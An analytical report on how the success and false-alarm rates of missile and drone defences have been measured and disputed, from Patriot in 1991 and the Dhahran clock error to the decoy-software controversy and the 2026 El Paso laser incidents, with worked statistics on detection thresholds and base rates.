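Sullivan and colleagues give the sequence as 96, 69 and 59 per cent. The House Committee on Government Operations' *Performance of the Patriot Missile in the Gulf War* lists 100, 96, 80 and 70 per cent, and then 52 per cent with high confidence in only 25. The accounts end differently mainly because they count different outcomes. Lewis and Postol (1993), in *Video Evidence on the Effectiveness of Patriot during the 1991 Gulf War*, explain that the Army claimed an overall success rate of just under 60 per cent and the destruction of 52 per cent of the warheads. The higher figure includes four "mission kills", in which the Army believed that Patriot had pushed a warhead off course or weakened its explosion. (The panel's reconstruction has 22 warheads destroyed out of 44, or 50 per cent, so the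 published totals do not match exactly.)

The 59 per cent also conceals a large difference between the two countries. The Army claimed success against about 40 per cent of the Scuds engaged over Israel and 70 per cent of those over Saudi Arabia:

0.40 × 16 + 0.70 × 28 = 26 successes out of 44.

The higher rate came from the country where investigators had searched the ground less thoroughly.

Much of the evidence for the higher estimates of Patriot's success in the war turned out to be unusable. In February 1992 the Army's project manager for Patriot claimed a success rate of about 70 per cent, relying on two documents that Davis and other auditors then examined. One was a spreadsheet compiled from telephone calls. In several cases, operators had reported destroying more warheads than the number of missiles Iraq had launched, and some entries had no supporting record. The officer responsible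 for the spreadsheet told the auditors that he had made it only to keep up with events, not to analyse Patriot's performance.

The other document, a draft report by the Army's Ballistic Research Laboratory, covered only about a third of the Saudi engagements. It relied on one engineer, who spent 24 days in Saudi Arabia and reached the impact sites days or weeks after the engagements, often after the craters had been filled and the debris removed. A photograph in the draft, presented as showing a warhead disabled by Patriot, actually showed a fuel tank. The Army dropped the spreadsheet, collected more records and produced the lower figures of April 1992.

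Auditors then examined the 25 per cent of engagements in which the Army had high confidence of a kill. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) reports strong evidence of a kill in about 9 per cent of the 44 engagements (about four) and weaker evidence in another 16 per cent (about seven). One sentence in a summary of the audit instead refers to 9 per cent of Patriot "launches", which would mean about 14 kills rather than four, because the Army fired 158 interceptors.

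The 9 per cent figure is the proportion of engagements with good evidence of success. It is not an estimate of Patriot's success rate, because Patriot may have destroyed other warheads without leaving such evidence. The Army counted 26 successes, 22 more than the four well-supported kills. Those 22 engagements make up half of the whole record, and the Army's score for them relied on weaker evidence.

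### What the displays, radar, craters and debris could show

Patriot's own display was the fastest source of reports of success, but one of the least reliable. A symbol appeared on the operator's screen when an interceptor's signal stopped at the moment the computer had predicted it would explode. This showed only that the interceptor had exploded about where and when the computer had calculated it should. Patriot's chief engineer told auditors that the system would record a kill even if the fuse went off at up to six times the distance needed for a likely kill. According to testimony quoted by the House Committee on Government Operations, Patriot batteries reported hits on the first day of operations in Israel on missiles that flew on and exploded on the ground.

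Radar records could have been much better evidence, but few exist. Patriot had no built-in recorder (GAO, *Patriot Missile Defense*, 1992), and US commanders refused to attach portable ones for fear that they might shut the system down. Operators could print some data by pressing a button, but they did not do so routinely. The best radar evidence was a Scud slowing sharply amid new debris just after a Patriot exploded. Even this needed care because, as the House committee noted, some Scuds that Patriot had not engaged also broke up and landed without exploding properly, just as the supposed kills did.

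Damage on the ground is good evidence of failure, because a crater from a large explosion means the warhead survived. The absence of a crater is much weaker evidence of success, since many Scuds came down in the desert or the sea. The laboratory nevertheless assumed in its report that Patriot had destroyed a warhead unless someone found damage. If searchers find only half of the craters, that rule gives a defence that stops nothing a score of 50 per cent.

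Damage across whole cities is another kind of evidence. Postol, who later challenged the SM-3 tests, started the public dispute in the winter of 1991–92 by comparing damage in Israel before and after Patriot arrived. Damage was greater afterwards, but the difference was too small to be statistically significant, so it did not show that Patriot had made matters worse. Postol still argued that the comparison was incompatible with a 96 per cent success rate. Charles Zraket, a former president of the MITRE research organisation, told Congress that an exploding Scud would demolish most kinds of house. He thought the lack of widespread devastation suggested that something had stopped many of the warheads.

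Recovered debris is the best evidence of a hit. A Scud warhead with holes from Patriot pellets was certainly close to an exploding interceptor. But a hit does not prove that the interceptor disabled the warhead, because some warheads failed without being hit. The Army reported four duds, one of which landed in Israel before Patriot was deployed there.

Israeli investigators had an easier job because most of the missiles fell around Tel Aviv, where teams could reach the sites quickly. They concluded that Patriot had succeeded far less often than the US Army reported. Moshe Arens, Israel's defence minister during the war, and Dan Shomron, its military chief of staff, both said later that Patriot had intercepted at most one Scud over Israel. Israel has not published the investigators' studies, so outsiders know their conclusions only from interviews and testimony.

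### The television videos

News crews filmed many of the engagements from hotel roofs in Riyadh, Dhahran and Tel Aviv. The Army did not use these videos to score its results. Lewis and Postol did, and their argument has six steps:

1. The air stops the hot gas from an exploding Patriot within a few milliseconds. The fireball therefore stays in one place and gives the analyst a fixed point, however much the camera shakes.
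2. Patriot's pellets are likely to destroy a warhead only within about 5 to 10 metres.
3. The bright object at the front of the falling debris is the warhead, because it is heavy for its width and the air slows it less than the other pieces.
4. The camera takes 30 frames a second, and a Scud at a typical intercept altitude travels about 70 metres between frames. Its position at the moment of the explosion is uncertain by up to that distance.
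5. If the gap between the Scud and the fireball is several times larger than this, the uncertainty cannot turn a miss into a hit.
6. If the fireball covers the Scud, the gap proves nothing. The analyst then has to check whether a fast object comes out on the same path and whether there is a flash when it reaches the ground.

The fifth step can be written as a formula. Let J be the distance that the Scud appears to move between two frames, and let the gap on the screen be N times J. The Patriot missed by at least

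(N − 1) × J.

Lewis and Postol measured a gap of about nine times J for one of the Patriots fired over Riyadh on 26 January 1991. If the fireball lay on the Scud's path, the camera angle shortened the gap and J by the same proportion, so J represents the full 70 metres and the miss was at least 560 metres. Without that assumption, J could represent as little as 7 metres at the least favourable camera angle they considered typical. The miss would still have been at least 56 metres, more than five times the lethal distance.

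They called an attempt a "clear miss" only if the gap was at least about three times J. At the same unfavourable angle, a gap of exactly three times J would guarantee a miss of only 14 metres, uncomfortably close to the lethal range. The gaps they measured averaged about ten times J, so few of their results depended on the exact threshold.

Lewis and Postol had found no destroyed warheads by the time the physicists' panel published its review. They had scored 32 intercept attempts. The Patriot clearly missed in 24 of them, and the fireball covered the Scud in the other eight. They had also scored 29 whole engagements, some from less complete footage. They counted 28 as failures and left one open because the missile may have landed outside the defended area.

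### The objections to the video argument

In *Postol's Video Analysis* (1992), GAO collected the opinions of experts, who said the videos Postol used could not show how many Scuds Patriot had hit. Test ranges film Patriot at 120 to 250 frames a second, and a single camera cannot measure depth. Peter Zimmerman, a physicist at CSIS, added that even a perfectly timed explosion would appear behind the Scud, because the Scud would have moved on before the next frame. GAO did not do a technical review of the tapes.

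Sullivan and colleagues agreed that a viewer could not tell a hit from a 20-metre miss on the videos. But Lewis and Postol had never claimed otherwise, and the misses they counted were much larger than 20 metres. Their formula already allows for a full frame of movement, which covers Zimmerman's point.

Camera crews did not film a random sample of engagements, broadcasters had edited some of the tapes, and industry officials suspected that footage of different engagements had been spliced together. Lewis and Postol used uncut tapes where they could get them, but recorded other engagements from television. Splicing is a concern when the evidence is a ground flash, because the flash might belong to another missile.

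Biased selection alone cannot explain the disagreement with the Army. The Army reported 18 failures in all 44 engagements, while Lewis and Postol reported 28 in the 29 they scored. Even if Patriot had succeeded in every unfilmed engagement, there would still be ten more failures than the Army reported. After removing possible duplicates and the open case, the panel still had 26. It then kept only the engagements with extensive damage or a ground flash, which left 19 failures, one more than the Army's total. If two of those 19 were successful deflections that Lewis and Postol had scored as failures, the contradiction would disappear, but only if nearly all the remaining engagements were also successes, which the panel considered extremely unlikely.

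In *Response to Science & Global Security Article*, Stein and Kantelis, both Raytheon engineers, and Zimmerman (1999) objected that Lewis and Postol had set a standard for success that was almost impossible to meet. They pointed out that a few pellets could ruin a warhead's fuse or pierce its casing without changing its path, so a bright object would still come out of the fireball and fall to the ground. A flash on impact would not prove that the warhead had exploded, because a heavy object hitting the ground at high speed can also produce one. They cited tests of an anti-tank missile with no explosive warhead, which made flashes that looked similar on video.

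They accepted eight of the 29 failures, all with extensive ground damage. Another 12 depended mainly on ground flashes, so their objection affects a large part of the total.

The panel's main answer was that the objects in the videos fell at the right speed for a detached warhead. An empty fuel tank would take 25 to 50 seconds to fall from 11 kilometres, and a warhead about ten. Lewis and Postol timed the fall in 12 attempts, and the average was 11.8 seconds. The panel also argued that a warhead either explodes on impact or is a dud, and the Army had reported only three duds among the Scuds that Patriot engaged. Stein and colleagues replied that the Army used "dud" only for warheads intact enough to identify. If they are right, other warheads also failed to explode, and this argument fails.

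Their alternative explanation for the flashes also has a weakness. They compared an exploding warhead, which releases about 1,100 million joules, with an intact missile hitting the ground, which releases more than twice as much. But most of the missiles broke up, and the panel estimated that a detached warhead would hit the ground with only 74 million joules, about a fifteenth of the energy an exploding one releases. It is uncertain whether a camera with unknown settings would show the difference.

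The most direct challenge came from two engagements in which the videos showed only clear misses. Stein and colleagues said that searchers had found Scud debris from both, one piece with holes from Patriot pellets and the other with Patriot parts embedded in it. They suggested that the missiles' paths had crossed at an angle, which Lewis and Postol's simple geometry did not allow for. Alternatively, someone may have matched the debris to the wrong engagement. Releasing the Army's score and evidence for each Scud would help settle such cases.

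### What the physicists' panel concluded

The panel did not measure the tapes itself, so it could not confirm every score. It judged the method sound and called the claim that the videos contained nothing useful "without merit". It thought another analysis was extremely unlikely to overturn the finding that Patriot had performed very poorly. One member, O'Dean Judd, had reservations about identifying the bright object as the warhead but supported the overall conclusions.

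In March 1994 the American Physical Society offered to compare the videos with the Army's classified data. The Pentagon declined, saying that another review would add little. The dispute was still going when Lewis and Postol (2000) defended the panel's conclusions in *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War*.

The videos make the Army's claimed 59 per cent success rate for Patriot very hard to believe. They give weaker support to the claim that Patriot destroyed no warheads at all, which is true only if every engagement with a doubtful flash or no usable footage also failed.

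### The clock error at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, a Scud missile hit an American barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. Alpha Battery, the Patriot unit protecting the nearby air base, failed to fire because of a small rounding error in its software that grew the longer the computer stayed on.

Patriot's computer counted time in tenths of a second since it was last switched on. To get seconds, the software multiplied this count by 0.1. In binary, 0.1 has infinitely many digits, as one third does in decimal, and the computer kept only as many as fitted in 24 bits. The error was about 0.000000095 seconds per count. After 100 hours the clock had counted 3.6 million tenths of a second, so the error was

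3,600,000 × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.34 seconds.

Once the radar detected a possible Scud, the computer used the object's speed and the time to predict where it would appear next. The radar then searched only a limited area around that position, called the range gate. The prediction should have depended only on the short interval between two radar detections, so the same error in both times would have cancelled out. The likely reason it did not, according to *Deadly Round-Off Error* (Saǧlam, 2016), is that programmers had added a more accurate time conversion to some parts of the software but not to others, so the computer subtracted an accurate time from an inaccurate one.

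The range gate moved further from the Scud the longer the system ran:

| Hours since restart | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The Patriot system would lose a Scud once the radar's search area had shifted by about 137 metres. The shift grew with running time, and Alpha Battery had been running for more than 100 hours, so its radar searched the wrong place and found nothing, and the system treated the original detection as false.

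The Army already knew about the error. According to GAO, the Patriot project office received Israeli data on 11 February showing the shift after eight hours. Engineers released corrected software on 16 February. On 21 February, the office warned users about "very long run times" but did not say how long, because officials assumed that nobody would run a battery long enough to lose a target. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. Restarting the computer, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have cleared the error.

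Designers had expected Patriot to move often and operate for only a few hours in one place. A thousand test shots fired within an hour of switching the system on would not have revealed this failure, because the range gate would have moved by no more than 7 metres. The Army ran an endurance test only after the war. Testers need to record how long a system has been running before each trial, just as they record the weather.

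A success rate that covers only the Scuds Patriot fired at would leave out the Dhahran Scud, the deadliest of the war. Lewis and Postol counted it as a failure. If the Army left it out of its 44 engagements, the panel's narrowest count of video failures falls from 19 to 18, which matches the Army's total, but the wider count still contradicts that total.

### Iron Dome and rockets headed for open ground

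Israel usually says that Iron Dome stops about 90 per cent of its targets. That figure covers only the rockets that the system tries to intercept, so it leaves out those that its computer calculates will land on open ground.

Suppose an enemy fires 1,000 rockets. Iron Dome's computer predicts that 600 will land harmlessly, so the system engages the other 400 and stops 360. The published success rate counts only the rockets engaged, so it is 90 per cent, although Iron Dome stopped 36 per cent of all those fired. If 40 of the 600 actually hit a town, Iron Dome stopped 360 of 440 dangerous rockets, or 82 per cent, but the published rate is still 90 per cent. Judging the system as a whole therefore also requires a count of the rockets it wrongly predicted would land harmlessly.

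Postol has disputed Iron Dome's success rate as well. He argued from videos of the fighting in 2012 that many interceptors approached the rockets from the side or from behind, where their fragments would be unlikely to reach the warhead. He put the true rate at perhaps 10 per cent or less. Defenders of the system answer that the videos show the interceptors' smoke trails but seldom the rockets, so nobody can reliably work out the angle at which the two met. They also point to the small number of deaths and damaged buildings.

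Postol's angle argument is weaker than the evidence for Patriot's clear misses. In 1991 the Scud and the explosion were often visible in the same frame, whereas the angle argument relies on an estimate of a path that the camera did not record. But a low death toll does not establish a 90 per cent success rate either, since sirens and shelters save lives even when a rocket gets through. A list of every engagement, checked against where rockets landed, would be much better evidence than either side has published.

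### Claims from the Iranian attacks and from Ukraine

After Iran's attack of April 2024, Israel's military said that it and its allies had stopped 99 per cent of more than 300 drones and missiles. These included about 170 slow drones, 30 cruise missiles and 120 ballistic missiles, and the ballistic missiles were much harder to stop. American officials told reporters that about half of the ballistic missiles had failed on their own and that nine had hit Israeli air bases. If so, the defenders stopped about 51 of the other 60, or 85 per cent. Neither figure measures the performance of any single weapon, because several countries used aircraft, ships and ground-based missiles.

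In October 2024 Iran fired about 180 ballistic missiles at Israel, which said it had intercepted most of them. Analysts later counted about 30 impacts at Nevatim air base in commercial satellite images. Those impacts alone mean the defence stopped at most about 150 of the missiles, or about 83 per cent. The images don't show whether Israel tried to stop the missiles that landed there or saved its interceptors to protect more valuable sites.

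Israeli officials claimed an interception rate of about 86 per cent against the roughly 550 ballistic missiles that Iran fired in June 2025. This figure, too, left out missiles that Israel judged harmless. Military censorship limited what Israeli journalists could report about impacts, so outsiders again relied partly on satellites. Researchers at Oregon State University found signs in satellite radar data that missiles had hit five military sites.

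Iran also fired 14 missiles at Al Udeid, the American air base in Qatar, that month. President Trump said that the defenders had shot down 13 and ignored one because it was no threat. Satellite images then showed damage to a dome that housed communications equipment, and the Pentagon confirmed that a missile had hit the base. Even if all 13 interceptions were genuine and the attempts were independent, 13 successes in 14 attempts give a lower bound of 0.70 on the probability of interception, at 95 per cent confidence.

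Ukraine has used Patriot against more kinds of ballistic missile than any other country, but the system's success rate there is difficult to determine. The Ukrainian air force regularly publishes counts of the missiles Russia launched and those Ukraine shot down. The Centre for Information Resilience, a British research group, used these counts to estimate that Ukraine stopped 37 per cent of ballistic missiles in August 2025 and 6 per cent in September. Because the counts come from one side of the war, these estimates do not independently confirm the kills.

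The denominator also counts missiles fired anywhere in the country, including at cities with no Patriot battery nearby. A low national interception rate may mean that Patriot missed, that Russia aimed where there was no Patriot, or that the crews had run short of interceptors. To separate these explanations, an analyst would need to know which missiles came within range of a working battery and how many interceptors the crew fired at each.

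## Measuring detection and classification errors

Ukraine's counts of missiles shot down, like the scores from American intercept tests, measure only how a defence responds to threats. A gun that fired at everything in the sky could score well on them. To find out whether a system also responds when there is no threat, testers have to expose it to birds, balloons, airliners and empty sky, and record what it does.

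Every case then falls into one of four boxes:

| | System reports a threat | System reports no threat |
|---|---|---|
| A threat is there | Correct detection | Missed detection |
| No threat is there | False alarm | Correct rejection |

A missed detection is a real threat that the system does not report, and a false alarm is a report of a threat where there is none. The detection rate is the number of correct detections divided by the number of real threats. The false-alarm rate is the number of false alarms divided by the number of harmless objects. A test in which every object is a real threat cannot measure the false-alarm rate, because it includes no harmless objects.

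False alarms can begin at two stages. A sensor may report an object when it has picked up only electrical noise, or a classifier may mistake a real bird for a drone. Testers should log these separately because they have different causes and fixes. They also need a fixed unit for counting false alarms, such as objects or tracks. If a radar keeps losing and finding the same bird, that bird could produce 30 tracks in an hour, which testers could log as one false alarm or 30.

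### Moving the threshold

A classifier usually gives each object a score and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold. Suppose harmless objects score 40 on average and drones score 70, and the scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. The curves overlap, so no threshold separates the groups perfectly:

| Threshold | Drones detected | Harmless objects flagged |
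|---|---|---|
| 45 | 99.4% | 30.9% |
| 50 | 97.7% | 15.9% |
| 55 | 93.3% | 6.7% |
| 60 | 84.1% | 2.3% |
| 65 | 69.1% | 0.6% |
| 70 | 50.0% | 0.1% |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. Changing the threshold moves the system to a different point on the same curve, and improving the curve itself requires a better sensor or classifier.

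A detection rate is useful only with the false-alarm rate at the same threshold. This classifier detects 99 per cent of drones at a threshold of 45 and flags only 0.1 per cent of harmless objects at a threshold of 70. A manufacturer could truthfully advertise both figures, even though the classifier cannot achieve them at the same time.

Analysts often summarise the whole curve by the area under it, which equals the chance that a randomly chosen drone scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless object. Here it is about 98 per cent. Such a high figure can mislead because it averages over settings that nobody would use, such as those that flag half of all birds.

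The best threshold depends on what each kind of mistake costs. If missing a threat is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the system should raise an alarm whenever the probability of a threat exceeds

1 / (1 + 100) ≈ 1 per cent.

A low alarm threshold may be sensible if the alarm only makes an operator look at a screen. If the alarm triggers a weapon near an airport, a false alarm does far more harm and the threshold should be much higher. One system may therefore need separate thresholds for alerting a person and for firing, and testers should measure error rates at both.

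### When real threats are rare

The share of alarms that are real also depends on the base rate, the share of all observed objects that really are threats. Suppose a system follows 10,000 tracks, of which 10 are hostile. Its classifier catches 99 per cent of the hostile ones and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. On average the result is:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 9.9 | 0.1 | 10 |
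| Harmless | 99.9 | 9,890.1 | 9,990 |
| Total | 109.8 | 9,890.2 | 10,000 |

Only 9.9 of the 109.8 alarms, or about 9 per cent, are real, even though the classifier performs no worse than advertised. Because there are 999 harmless tracks for every hostile one, even a small error rate on the harmless tracks produces most of the alarms.

If the same classifier were tested on equal numbers of hostile and harmless objects, 99 per cent of its alarms would be real. Testers like balanced samples because they measure both error rates efficiently, and this is fine as long as nobody assumes that 99 per cent of alarms in the field will also be real. Overall accuracy is even less helpful. The classifier labels 99 per cent of the 10,000 tracks correctly, but a broken one that never raised an alarm would label 99.9 per cent correctly.

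Catching every hostile track would raise the share of real alarms only from 9.0 to 9.1 per cent. Reducing the false-alarm rate would raise it much more. For half of the alarms to be real, the system could flag only about one in 1,000 harmless tracks, and for nine in ten to be real, only about one in 9,000.

Another way to raise the share of alarms that are real is to require a second sensor to confirm each detection. If a camera has the same error rates as the radar and its errors are independent, about 9.8 hostile tracks and one harmless track pass both checks, so 91 per cent of alarms are real. However, missed detections double, from 1 to 2 per cent. Independence is doubtful here, as it is for interceptors fired in a salvo, because one cause can produce both errors. For example, a large hovering bird may resemble a drone on both radar and camera.

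### How much exposure a false-alarm claim needs

The zero-failure rule from reliability testing also works for mistakes that can happen at any moment. If wrongful engagements occur independently at an average rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

T = ln(20) / λ ≈ 3 / λ.

To show with 95 per cent confidence that a system wrongly engages something less than once per 1,000 hours, testers need about 3,000 hours, or 125 days of continuous running, without a wrongful engagement. They need about 4,740 hours if the test plan allows one wrongful engagement, and about 6,300 if it allows two.

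The same number of test hours without a wrongful engagement can support different claims, depending on the traffic. Over a busy port with 50 harmless objects an hour, 3,000 such hours include 150,000 chances for a wrongful engagement and support a claim of less than one per 50,000 objects. Over a desert with one harmless object an hour, they support a claim of less than one per 1,000 objects. Testers should report the traffic as well as the hours.

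Detection and classification errors are much cheaper to measure than intercept performance, because nobody has to fire. Testers can leave a system running beside an airport with its weapon disconnected and record what it would have engaged. Identifying each recorded object is harder. Airliners broadcast their identity, but somebody has to identify birds and balloons from camera footage, and that person may make the same mistakes as the classifier. Measuring missed detections still requires flying real drones whose positions are known.

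### The dispute over the 1997 decoy software

The longest public argument about a military classifier was about software for telling warheads from decoys in space. A kill vehicle can hit only one object, so if it picks a decoy, it makes a false alarm and also misses the warhead.

On 24 June 1997 a rocket carried a Boeing infrared sensor past a mock warhead and nine decoys. TRW, Boeing's subcontractor, ran its classification software on the ground afterwards. According to GAO, the software extracted features from each object's infrared signal, compared them with those engineers expected from a warhead and from each type of decoy, and ranked the objects. In August TRW reported that the software had ranked the mock warhead first. A program that ranked the ten objects at random would put the warhead first one time in ten, so even an undisputed result from one flight would have been weak evidence.

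Boeing and TRW called the test a "success" and the sensor's performance "excellent" without defining either word. The sensor's detectors had run 20 to 30 per cent hotter than intended, its power supply was noisy, and it had produced more than 200 times as many false alarms as Boeing's requirement allowed, mostly from noise that looked like objects. A Boeing engineer tracked the real objects by hand because the automatic tools were not ready. GAO noted that so many false alarms could overwhelm a fully automatic tracker. TRW's claim therefore covered only classification, after an engineer had done the tracking by hand.

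By then TRW was facing a lawsuit from Nira Schwartz, an engineer it had hired in 1995. In February 1996 she told the company that a planned addition to the software, a mathematical filter for extracting features, did not work, and demanded that TRW inform the Pentagon. TRW fired her in March, and in April she sued under the False Claims Act, which allows a private person to sue on the government's behalf over false claims made to it. She later extended the suit to the main software and the 1997 flight. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a campaign group, reported that TRW had promised to pick out the warhead more than 95 per cent of the time, and that the true figure was 5 to 15 per cent. Both percentages are hard to interpret without a description of the decoys and of the information about them that the software was given in advance.

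Nichols Research, a contractor that helped the Pentagon supervise the project, tested the main software in 48 simulated scenarios. It reported that in 45 of them the probability of choosing the warhead was high enough to meet the requirement. The resulting 94 per cent is the share of scenarios passed, not the probability of choosing the warhead. The simulated decoys were simpler than those on the 1997 flight, and Nichols gave the software perfect information about how every object would look.

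Nichols at first nearly agreed with Schwartz about the filter. In 1996 it built its own version and found that the filter needed a great deal of advance knowledge and was unlikely to help. In 1998, after TRW's engineers had explained their design, Nichols changed its version and found that it could perform well against simple threats. *Investigation of Alleged Research Misconduct by Lincoln Laboratory Members* (Godfrey, 2007) reports that TRW had removed the filter from the main software before the flight, so this part of the dispute had no bearing on the 1997 result.

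A Pentagon investigator doubted that Nichols could be objective, so the missile defence programme asked five scientists from government-funded research centres for a second review. They reported in January 1999 that the software was well designed and that they had reproduced TRW's result. They also called the software fragile, because it was unlikely to work if real objects did not look as expected. Two months later the Justice Department declined to join Schwartz's lawsuit.

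The five scientists used signals that Boeing and TRW had already processed, about a third of what the sensor had collected, and built their expected features from 200 of TRW's simulations. Nichols had the raw signals but never ran the software on them. Its engineers thought doing so would take two weeks once they had some missing information. GAO concluded in 2002 that neither review had proved or disproved TRW's claim.

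#### The missing seconds

Much of the argument was about the two-thirds of the signals that TRW had left out. Most came from early in the flight, when the sensor's temperature was fluctuating, and critics and defenders broadly agreed that these were of little use. The signals from the last seconds mattered more, and Schwartz alleged that TRW had dropped them because the software had begun to choose a decoy. The five scientists understood that TRW had stopped using the signals when objects started to leave the sensor's view, but GAO found that several seconds were missing from before that point. Boeing said instead that the images had begun to blur as the sensor flew past.

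Godfrey, who directed the Air Force's research office, had access to the classified data. He reported that the scientists had analysed 17 seconds of it and that about seven more were usable (some critics had said 11). In those seven seconds the software still ranked the warhead first, but the probability it gave to one decoy rose sharply near the end. A retired scientist who had worked on TRW's analysis attributed this to the objects' rapid motion across the sensor's view. The two reviewers Godfrey was investigating replied that the kill vehicle would have chosen its target before then.

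That reply may be right, but it needed a rule fixed before the flight for when the software had to commit itself.

#### The quarrel at MIT

In May 2000 Postol, the MIT critic of Patriot's record, wrote to the White House and alleged that Boeing and TRW had tampered with the data and that the sensor could not tell the warhead from the decoys at all. The FBI found the tampering charge unfounded and called the claim about the sensor a scientific dispute.

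Two of the five reviewers worked at Lincoln Laboratory, which MIT runs, and in 2001 Postol asked the university to investigate their report as fraudulent. According to *Report to the Provost* (Canizares, Dinneen and colleagues, 2006), Edward Crawley, an MIT professor with a security clearance, drafted a finding that there was no evidence of misconduct and no need to investigate further. He withdrew that conclusion after two detailed replies from Postol, and in November 2002 he listed six questions that only a full investigation could answer. Postol told reporters that this was potentially "the most serious fraud that we've seen at a great American university", according to Government Executive's *University investigates possible missile defense study cover-up* (2003).

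Secrecy then stopped both proceedings. *TRW Missile Suit Dismissed* (Los Angeles Times, 2003) reports that a federal judge dismissed Schwartz's lawsuit in February 2003 after government lawyers argued that it could endanger national security. Congressman Howard Berman's office objected that a court could surely have heard some of the allegations, since GAO had examined many of them in an unclassified report. In May the MDA refused to let MIT's investigators see the classified documents.

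The Pentagon finally appointed Godfrey in 2006. He found no research misconduct, though he thought the reviewers should have mentioned the faulty sensor and had been "generous" in praising the software. He also judged official statements about what the flight had demonstrated to be "overly broad" and not fully supported by the data. Postol had argued that the reviewers could not have found an oscillation in the signal, because the published graphs showed none. Godfrey's team settled that point because it had access to the data, where it found the oscillation and reproduced part of the calculation.

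The dispute nevertheless continued in February 2008, when an article in MIT's student newspaper, The Tech (2008), accused Lincoln Laboratory's managers of scientific fraud, citing Crawley's doubts about the signal analysis.

TRW showed that its software had ranked the warhead first on part of the data from one flight. The critics showed that the sensor had malfunctioned, that the analysis was selective and that the software depended on advance knowledge, but not that the software would have chosen a decoy on usable data. Godfrey cleared the reviewers of dishonesty, but he was not asked to determine whether the software worked, and the reviewers' honesty does not by itself establish that it did.

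Further flights against unfamiliar decoys could have answered the question, but the programme had chosen a different design, Raytheon's kill vehicle, in 1998, which removed the practical need for an answer. The Los Angeles Times' *Antimissile Test Report Faulted* says the Pentagon and the contractors called GAO's findings irrelevant because of that choice. Security classification kept outsiders from working out the answer themselves.

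### The moon and the sun

TRW's engineers had at least planned for the objects their software encountered, but some of the most serious false alarms have come from inputs that designers had not considered.

On 5 October 1960, a new American early-warning radar at Thule, Greenland, reported a large missile attack. By most accounts, the computer gave the warning a certainty of 99.9 per cent. The radar had detected the moon rising over Norway. Its signals took more than two and a half seconds to reach the moon and return, much longer than an echo from any missile, and the computer wrongly processed the late echoes as coming from far closer objects. The certainty figure was worthless because it was calculated by comparing missiles only with the alternatives the designers had allowed for, which did not include the moon.

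On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported the launch of one American missile and then four more. Its satellites viewed the missile fields from a shallow angle so that a rocket's flame would stand out against space. That night the sun, the satellite and high clouds lined up so that reflected sunlight looked like flames. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, judged the report a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles and partly because ground radars had detected nothing.

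A few weeks of recording at Thule, with the warnings disconnected, would probably have revealed the problem, since the moon rises nearly every day. The Soviet fault was much harder to find because it appeared only when sun, satellite and cloud aligned in a particular way. A test of 3,000 clean hours covers about a third of a year and could easily miss such an alignment. The calculation behind the 3,000 hours assumes that test conditions match those of later use, and a seasonal fault breaks that assumption. Testers can reduce this risk by listing natural sources of signals and simulating each one, but they can simulate only the sources they think of.

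### The laser and the balloon near El Paso

Late on 10 February 2026, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) closed the airspace around El Paso, Texas, up to 18,000 feet. It announced that the closure would last ten days but lifted it about eight hours later. The Transportation Secretary, Sean Duffy, blamed a drone flown by a Mexican cartel and said that "the threat has been neutralized".

In NPR's *El Paso airspace closure due to use of U.S. military anti-drone technology* (2026), an unnamed US official gives a different account. The official said the Pentagon had let Customs and Border Protection use a high-energy laser against a suspected cartel drone, which now appeared to have been a Mylar party balloon. An official who spoke to Fox News also described a balloon but said the military had shot it down. Associated Press' *US military used laser to take down Border Protection drone,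 lawmakers say* (2026) reports that the border agency fired but did not hit a target.

The reason for the closure is also disputed. Several sources said the FAA acted because the Pentagon wanted to use the laser before a safety meeting planned for 20 February (Muntean, Bertrand and colleagues, 2026, *Surprise US military plans to use counter-drone laser triggered El Paso airspace*). In June, Representative Gabe Vasquez was still pressing the Pentagon for a report (Lopez, 2026, *US Rep. Gabe Vasquez seeks report on what caused El Paso airport*).

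The object was probably a party balloon, but this is unconfirmed. Several news organisations reported it, citing unnamed officials who disagree about who fired. If the officials are right about the balloon, this false alarm was far easier to foresee than the one in 1983. Party balloons are common, their metal coating reflects radar, and a tester can buy a hundred of them for less than one target drone.

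A better-documented mistake followed within weeks. On 26 February the military said it had used a laser on a "seemingly threatening" drone near Fort Hancock, about 50 miles from El Paso. Lawmakers said the drone belonged to the border agency. *After airspace snafus, Pentagon and FAA agree to conduct anti-drone laser tests* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the two agencies then agreed to test the laser at White Sands in March to address the FAA's safety concerns. Testing whether the beam endangers airliners would be valuable, but it would not measure how often crews mistake a balloon or a friendly drone for a hostile drone.

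### Results from the border laser

*Drone activity at U.S.-Mexico border drops 75% after U.S. uses laser weapon* (CBS News) reports figures that officials gave in September 2026 for counter-drone defence along the border. Since January, the military had stopped 300 drones that officials linked to cartels, and lasers had brought down 11 of them over ten days from late August. The figures leave out drones that got through and harmless objects that soldiers flagged or hit, so nobody can calculate a detection rate or a false-alarm rate from them.

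The officials treated August as the laser's debut, which leaves out two cases in February. Including them brings the total to 13 reported targets. If the lawmakers are right, one of these (8 per cent) was not hostile, and if the balloon reports are also right, two (15 per cent) were not. The sample is tiny, and soldiers may have fired at other objects without anyone reporting it, but officials cannot estimate the error rate from a record that starts after the known mistakes.

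CBS News also watched a test in which soldiers flew one small quadcopter over an empty field, tracked it by camera with a video-game controller and shot it down with a laser. The test showed that the laser could destroy a drone, but the crew had no chance to make a false alarm because everyone involved knew what the object was. Releasing balloons, birds and friendly drones alongside the quadcopter, without telling the crew which was which, would have tested classification as well.

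Officials said drone activity in the Rio Grande Valley had fallen by about 75 per cent since the laser's arrival, though they accepted that cartels might have changed their routes. A fall like that increases the share of alarms that are false, even if the equipment and crews stay the same. Suppose a unit sees 40 hostile drones and 1,000 harmless objects in a week, detects 99 per cent of the drones and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless objects. About 80 per cent of its alarms are real, but if the number of drones falls to 10, only about half are.

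## Testing systems that contain machine learning

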